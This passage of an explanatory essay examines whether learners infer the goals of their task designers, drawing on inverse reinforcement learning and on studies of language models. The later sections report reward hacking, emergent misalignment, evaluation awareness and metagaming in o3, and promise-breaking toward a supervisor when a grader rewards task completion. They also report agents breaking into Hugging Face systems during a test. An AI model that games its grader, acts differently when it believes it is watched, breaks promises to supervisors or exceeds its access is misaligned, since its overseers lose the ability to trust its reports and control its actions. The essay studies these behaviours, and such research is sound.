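where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}}$ measures how badly the current reward function explains a few demonstrations of the task, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. What the demonstrators always want can go into $\theta$, and the demonstrations supply what they want this time. But Xu and colleagues decided in advance that the network would output rewards, and that demonstrators would tend to choose routes with high rewards. Their method doesn't test whether a network would represent goals without these instructions.

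### Recovering a goal from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The observer sees which action the agent takes in each state and knows which states each action can lead to, but doesn't see the rewards.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, which happens to pass through a square $y$. The agent would behave the same way in this maze whether only $x$ is rewarding or $y$ is also rewarding but less so. A second maze, with walls in different places, can show that the agent values $y$. A third can show how much, for example if the agent goes to $y$ instead of $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4.

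Some ambiguity about the agent's rewards always remains. Adding the same constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change any choice. This ambiguity is harmless, like measuring a price in cents instead of dollars. An observer also can't rule out that the agent finds everything equally rewarding and happens to behave this way.

Amin and Singh show that if the observer can make any action lead anywhere, it needs few environments to find out the rest. The observer offers the agent choices between pairs of states and eliminates the loser of each pair until only the best state remains. A similar procedure finds the worst state. The observer then offers, for each of the other states, a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Many of these choices fit into one environment. With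 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of the range of rewards, about 21 environments are enough.

They also ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares with a more limited observer, who could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the observer saw the agent in only one maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and method got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

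Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated exactly how much a single environment leaves open. Their agent isn't perfectly consistent. It takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and it takes better actions more often. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, let $\gamma$ be the weight the agent gives to the future, and let $\lambda$ measure how random its choices are. Now choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. The reward

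$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains the agent's choices perfectly, whatever the numbers $v(s)$ are. With 100 states and 4 actions, the observer has to find 400 rewards. The choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 100 numbers remain free. The reason is that an action may be attractive in itself or because of where it leads, and one environment can't separate the two.

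Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards, up to a constant, if those rewards are the same in both and the environments differ in the right way. It can be enough that the agent cares more about the future in one than in the other.

An agent's inconsistency helps a learner infer its preferences. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour shows only that this action was at least as good as the others. If it sometimes takes a worse action, the frequency of that choice also shows how much worse the action is. The puzzle designer who always chooses size 6 and time 2 therefore gives the learner little evidence about their preferences. If the designer occasionally chose other settings by mistake, the frequency of each could show what matters to them.

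The observer may not need the full reward function to predict behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a test of whether observations from some environments are enough to predict behaviour in another. The observations are enough if watching the agent in the new environment would add no information about its rewards. Every reward function that fits the old behaviour then gives the same predictions for the new environment, even if the functions differ in other respects. This test is a precise form of the coverage condition for a goal model.

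In one simulation by Rolland and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid while wind pushes it in random directions. The agent can't affect the wind, and they prove that in such cases no number of observations determines the rewards. But the rewards they recovered from observing agents under four wind distributions still led to the right behaviour under new ones. A table of habits would have needed an entry for each distribution. They got a similar result for a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random.

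Rolland and colleagues mostly describe several agents with the same rewards, but they note that one agent in a changing environment would work equally well. A single designer can therefore provide enough evidence of a goal.

All these results assume the observer already knows that the agent maximises a reward and that the rewards stay the same across environments. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the observer doesn't know $\gamma$. In a small example with two observed policies, every pair of values for $\gamma$ had a reward function that reproduced the behaviour exactly, but about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks. A learner can therefore represent its designer as having a goal, fit the training data perfectly, and still predict badly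 in new circumstances because it inferred the wrong goal.

### When the designer may not be rational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop the assumption that people choose roughly what is best for them. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, which many pairs of planner and reward function can produce.

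The puzzle designer may want half the solvers to succeed and be good at arranging it. But the designer could also want to avoid that outcome and always do the opposite of what would avoid it. In general, if $(p,R)$ fits a person's behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, which gives the person the opposite goal and makes them as bad at pursuing it as they were good at pursuing the original. More observations can't distinguish the two descriptions, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment.

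Mindermann and Armstrong show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these contrived ones. If we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing. A person who has no goal and always follows $\pi$ and a person whose only goal is to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes also have short descriptions. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, without a formal proof, that the description most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to say exactly how human biases work.

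This is a serious problem for a system meant to help its designer, since it might pursue the opposite of what the designer wants. It matters much less to a learner that only has to predict the designer's next task, because a goal and its opposite lead to the same predictions here.

The result also means that finding something like a reward function in a network isn't enough to show that the network models the designer as having a fixed purpose. A function that rewards whatever the designer usually does is equivalent to a table of the designer's habits. Only a test in new circumstances could show that the network had learned habits rather than a purpose.

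### Comparing goals with reactions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to decide whether goals or habits describe a system better. A *device* there is a system we describe directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, while an *agent* is one we describe by what it tries to achieve. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. We can say that it starts heating when the temperature is too low, or that it tries to keep the temperature near the setting.

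They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour $y$, given the inputs $x$:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is the average over all the devices.

The test case was a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons and took a shortest path to it, with some mistakes. The table gives each description's loss in nats, and a lower loss means a better fit.

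| Behaviour of the triangle | Loss as a device | Loss as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path gives a difference of 6.9 nats, which makes an agent over 900 times more likely than a device. The triangle could waste many steps and still look like an agent, because no simple reaction to its surroundings would have brought it to the balloon.

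In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a constant goal, the agent description had a loss of 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, its loss fell to 30.3. A learner that assumes a fixed purpose could thus mistake a designer who changes goals for one with no goal.

The same comparison applies to the puzzle designer. Suppose the extra time can be any whole number of minutes from 0 to 10, and the learner of habits uses the add-one rule separately for each size limit, as Orseau and colleagues' devices do for each situation. This learner's log loss on the first puzzle under a new limit is $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. If the designer keeps making the same choice, the loss falls to 1 bit on the tenth puzzle and about 0.14 on the hundredth. A learner that attributes the right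 goal to the designer has almost no loss from the start. The evidence for a goal therefore comes mainly from the first few puzzles under each new limit, and a thousand more under a familiar limit add little.

The comparison depends on which devices we allow. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices can be arbitrary computer programs, some of them contain a planner and a goal, and the device description is then only slightly longer than the agent description. So the question of whether a network has learned habits or a goal makes sense only if we limit what counts as a habit, for instance to a table of cases or a simple reaction.

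Their probabilities also concern how well an observer can describe a system from outside, not which description a network would learn from the same behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. It attempts experiments in more complex environments and also considers the internal mechanisms of the systems it measures.

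### Teachers that react to the learner

A magazine's size limit has nothing to do with the learner. In an *adaptive curriculum*, the learner's own progress changes the tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced a well-known method of this kind, PAIRED, in 2020. One network builds environments such as mazes, and the learner and a second solver both try to complete them. The builder's reward is

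$$U_{\text{second solver}}-U_{\text{learner}},$$

where $U$ is a solver's score. An impossible maze earns the builder nothing, because both solvers fail, and neither does a maze that both solve equally well. The builder does best with mazes that the second solver can complete and the learner can't. Its reward rule never changes, but the mazes that satisfy the rule do, because the learner keeps improving. People who select tasks can react to solvers too, as the ARC-AGI team did when it chose tasks that would resist existing methods.

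The puzzle designer would also have to react if the solvers improved. Their success rate is $b-0.1\cdot\text{size}+0.05\cdot\text{time}$, where $b$ measures their ability. As $b$ rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.4, a designer who keeps the time at 2 has to raise the size from 6 to 8 and then to 10 to hold the success rate at 0.5.

A learner can keep up with these changes without knowing the designer's goal, because training keeps changing its weights. Soon after the puzzles change from size 6 to size 8, training can replace the habit of expecting size 6 with that of expecting size 8. The learner can also absorb whatever stays the same throughout the curriculum. If nearly every maze has a solution, for example, it can learn to keep searching.

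The learner has more reason to represent the teacher's rule if it must predict the next task and each sample includes the learner's own recent scores. High scores would then mean a harder task is coming. Even so, the learner could store a separate expectation for each level of success, or learn that the right size at time 2 is always $10b-4$. It would need to represent the goal itself only if something else changed too, such as the size limit.

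An experimenter could test whether the teacher's reactions matter by training two learners on the same tasks in the same order. The teacher would adapt the tasks to the first learner, and the second would receive a recording of them. Both would see their own recent scores and predict how hard the next task will be. The scores should be much more useful to the first learner, because the second learner's successes and failures don't affect what comes next. After training, the experimenter could limit the size of the tasks for the first time and check whether the first learner predicts that the teacher will make them harder in some other way.

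## Language models trained further on designed tasks

Most current language models are trained on designed tasks only after they have learned to predict text by millions of authors. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a laboratory trains the model to predict example answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a *grader* (usually an automated process) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If one laboratory designs or selects all these tasks, the model gains nothing by inferring which laboratory is responsible for them. But the model starts this training with what it has already learned about authors, and the laboratory may use many graders.

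### Constant traits become defaults

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Afterwards, the model also answered questions from general conversations in capitalised Spanish. We would expect this if it had absorbed the habits of whoever wrote the answers.

The experimenters could prevent this by adding one sentence to every training example, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem and left the answers unchanged. When they tested the fine-tuned model on new questions without the instruction, it answered in English, often still in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

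They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of its answers that showed only one of the two traits when the test prompt asked it to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None about either trait | 2% | 0% |
| To respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| To write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The method is sensitive to wording. Without the request to be concise, the 75% fell to 35%.

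Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To see how this could work, suppose the model chooses between English and Spanish, and gives Spanish a probability $p$. The first training step on a Spanish answer raises the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to $1-p$. If $p$ is 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction lowers this factor from 0.99 to 0.10, which makes the increase in the score about nine-tenths smaller.

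In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that gave the right output only for the one test case shown in the problem. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Every training example was a hack, yet with two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning. The method also made a Llama model rely less on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, a Gemma model agree less often with users' wrong answers, and Qwen write less hostile replies to Reddit posts. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour worked much worse.

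Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. This fits the explanation based on surprise, but a fifth case does not. None of the instructions made the original Qwen model hack, yet some of them later prevented it from learning to.

### Why the same data can teach different things

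In the Spanish experiment, every training example paired the instruction with a Spanish answer, so the examples fitted "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" equally well. The model's earlier training must have favoured the second, presumably because it had already learned to follow instructions.

Tan and colleagues tested the role of earlier training. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers, all under Alice's name. When they called the model Bob again, it still answered in Spanish. But a fresh copy trained only on Alice's German answers answered in German even when called Bob. The name Alice could account for the German only if the model had already associated the two.

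Whether a network turns a constant habit into a general default thus depends on both the new data and what the network already knows. A network trained only on tasks starts without that knowledge, so it should have fewer alternatives to absorbing the habit.

Inoculation doesn't remove the trait entirely. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the unwanted behaviour with related prompts, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes inoculated GPT-4.1 models that misbehaved under some harmless-looking prompts. The models had apparently learned to show the trait in certain contexts, including some the experimenters hadn't intended.

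### Examples that suggest a purpose

A model can also draw broader conclusions from a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws became more likely to express hostile views about humans in unrelated conversations, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in the examples and moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the effect. A longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also greatly reduced it, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

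Betley and colleagues also added an educational reason for wanting insecure code, and the models then didn't become broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues later found that these models still wrote insecure code at similar rates, so the stated purpose changed how they generalised even though they learned the same narrow habit. This is better evidence of intention-level inference than most probe results, because a difference in coding style can't explain it.

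However, the model may infer something vaguer than a purpose. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training on answers that expressed only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Such tastes don't imply malign intent, so the model may have learned only that the speaker was unlike an ordinary assistant, much as other models seem to form a broad impression of a user as agreeable or difficult.

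These results complicate the distinction between absorbing a designer and representing one. The model has already learned about many kinds of author from text. Fine-tuning on one designer's examples could raise the prior probability $P(\theta)$ of one kind. The designer's influence would then be part of the learned prior, but as a shift towards an author with aims rather than just a set of habits.

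### Traits in unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from examples that don't appear to contain it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher language model writes training data for a student model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats while it continues sequences of numbers. The student trains on these numbers and sometimes becomes fond of cats too.

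Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1, using a preference for owls. The model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training, and 25% of the time after training on about 30,000 examples written by a copy instructed to love owls. An inoculation prompt about hating owls prevented the change, but one about loving birds didn't. The trained model may therefore have learned to favour the word "owl" rather than to share the copy's preference.

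Cloud and colleagues didn't observe subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models. The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in GPT-4.1.

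A laboratory that trains a model on the output of an earlier version could pass on traits in this way without noticing. Human designers don't share a starting network with their learner, so we can't conclude that a puzzle author's preference for certain animals would be passed to a network through number puzzles.

### Reasoning about graders

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model occasionally wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Such remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

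Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of this *evaluation awareness* in a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve o3's capabilities and came before any safety training. During this training, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training tasks weren't alignment tests, and stayed at zero on capability tests.

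A broader kind of reasoning, which the researchers call *metagaming*, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about how someone scores or monitors a task, when the scoring or monitoring is outside the scenario the task describes. It increased even where the total amount of reasoning hardly changed.

In one scenario, the model learned that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more as training went on. This increase did not occur in another version, where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent deployment. Similarly, the agents in Overcooked represented their partners best when doing so helped them choose an action.

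A model may write about a grader without the grader affecting what it does. In another alignment test, o3 came to reason about oversight more often, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A model may also use an estimate of the grader without mentioning it. After later training, metagaming in a test about falsifying logs fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

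### Changing what the model knows about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test for an effect on behaviour. They wrote thousands of fictional documents about what a grader rewards and what others, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, want. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.

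Two opposing parties are necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it. Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model shows a feature $f$ when the grader $G$ favours it and the other party $D$ opposes it. The influence of the grader is then

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive difference means that the model tends to side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

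They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in the same stretch of reinforcement learning. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to every other party's. The relative influence of users, the leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they learned from the documents.

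In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and the leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Share of promises broken | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
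| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it learned from the documents, and a fixed habit of finishing tasks could have produced it. The fall to 9% shows that what the model had learned about the grader and the leadership strongly affected its choice. This kind of test can separate a stored habit from a goal model, because a habit of finishing tasks shouldn't depend on who rewards completion.

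The documents may have affected the model in other ways. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the documents' emphasis on honesty. The researchers also couldn't rule out that other features of the documents favoured one party.

They cite supporting evidence from inside another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Linear probes found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic changed the activations to weaken the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This evidence is stronger than the model's written reasoning because it combines a probe with an intervention.

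### A grader that the agents misjudged

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to more than a thousand records of the agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

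Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check.

A stored habit could hardly explain such a specific and mistaken assumption. The agents formed it while they worked, from text they had read, and it guided what they did next. But they were estimating how they would be scored, and METR's findings don't show whether they also represented what the people behind the test were trying to learn.

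### Where the concept of a grader comes from

A language model could have learned the concept of a task designer from text. The web is full of descriptions of exams, referees and software tests, so a model trained on it can already describe someone who sets a task and judges the result. Højmark and colleagues' documents also show that a model can learn about its grader by reading and then act on what it learned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar result: fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score better on safety tests, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

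Alternatively, reinforcement learning could have made the concept of a task designer useful. If some of a laboratory's graders reward short answers and others reward long ones, a model can score higher by telling them apart. With only one grader, it can learn the length that grader rewards as a habit.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, studied a model whose developers publish saved versions from every stage of training. They found that the model mentioned being evaluated in only about 1% of samples during its initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning raised this share substantially, training on preferences between pairs of answers then greatly reduced it, and reinforcement learning raised it again. About three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled it.

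A model may know what an examiner is long before it learns to reason about its own task in writing, so the low share during training on text doesn't mean that the concept was missing. The rise during supervised fine-tuning shows that such remarks can become common without rewards. Text and supervised examples alone can't explain the later increase, since reinforcement learning was the only stage still running.

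The most plausible account combines both explanations, with text supplying the concept and reinforcement learning increasing its use. Changes in o3's vocabulary fit this account. Early in the stretch of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model rarely wrote words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to oversight outside the scenario, so training had apparently adapted existing words to a new use.

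It is less clear that variety among graders caused the increase. The comparisons between saved versions of o3 and OLMo show the effect of more training, not of more graders. If the tasks kept changing, a learner might also benefit from representing a single grader with constant standards, just as representing a designer's fixed purpose can help it predict new tasks. Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of two models that had learned to reward-hack. When the models chose between two styles of code, the grader's average influence was 86 percentage points in one reward-hacking model, compared with 33 in its original version, but only 15 in the other, compared with 2.

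### What carries over to a system trained on tasks alone

The mechanism that turns a constant trait into a default doesn't require language. A network trained from random weights on one author's puzzles also changes most where it gave the correct answer a low probability, and it has learned nothing earlier about authors that would let it attribute the author's habits to a person. The fine-tuning experiments therefore support the prediction that the network will absorb those habits, though they don't test it.

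The results on graders apply less well to a puzzle network, which can't read a document about its grader and doesn't write out its reasoning. Even if language models represent graders in detail, a network that has never learned from text might not develop similar representations from the same tasks.

A network trained on tasks alone could still benefit from telling graders apart if they reward different answers and each sample contains a clue about which grader applies. For example, a coloured border around a puzzle could indicate whether the grader rewards the shortest solution or the most symmetrical one. Training could then lead the network to represent the difference, but the representation might only switch between two scoring rules. A language model can connect such a switch to what it learned from text about examiners, including why they set tests and what they hope to find out. The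 network trained on tasks alone would have to learn all of that from the tasks.
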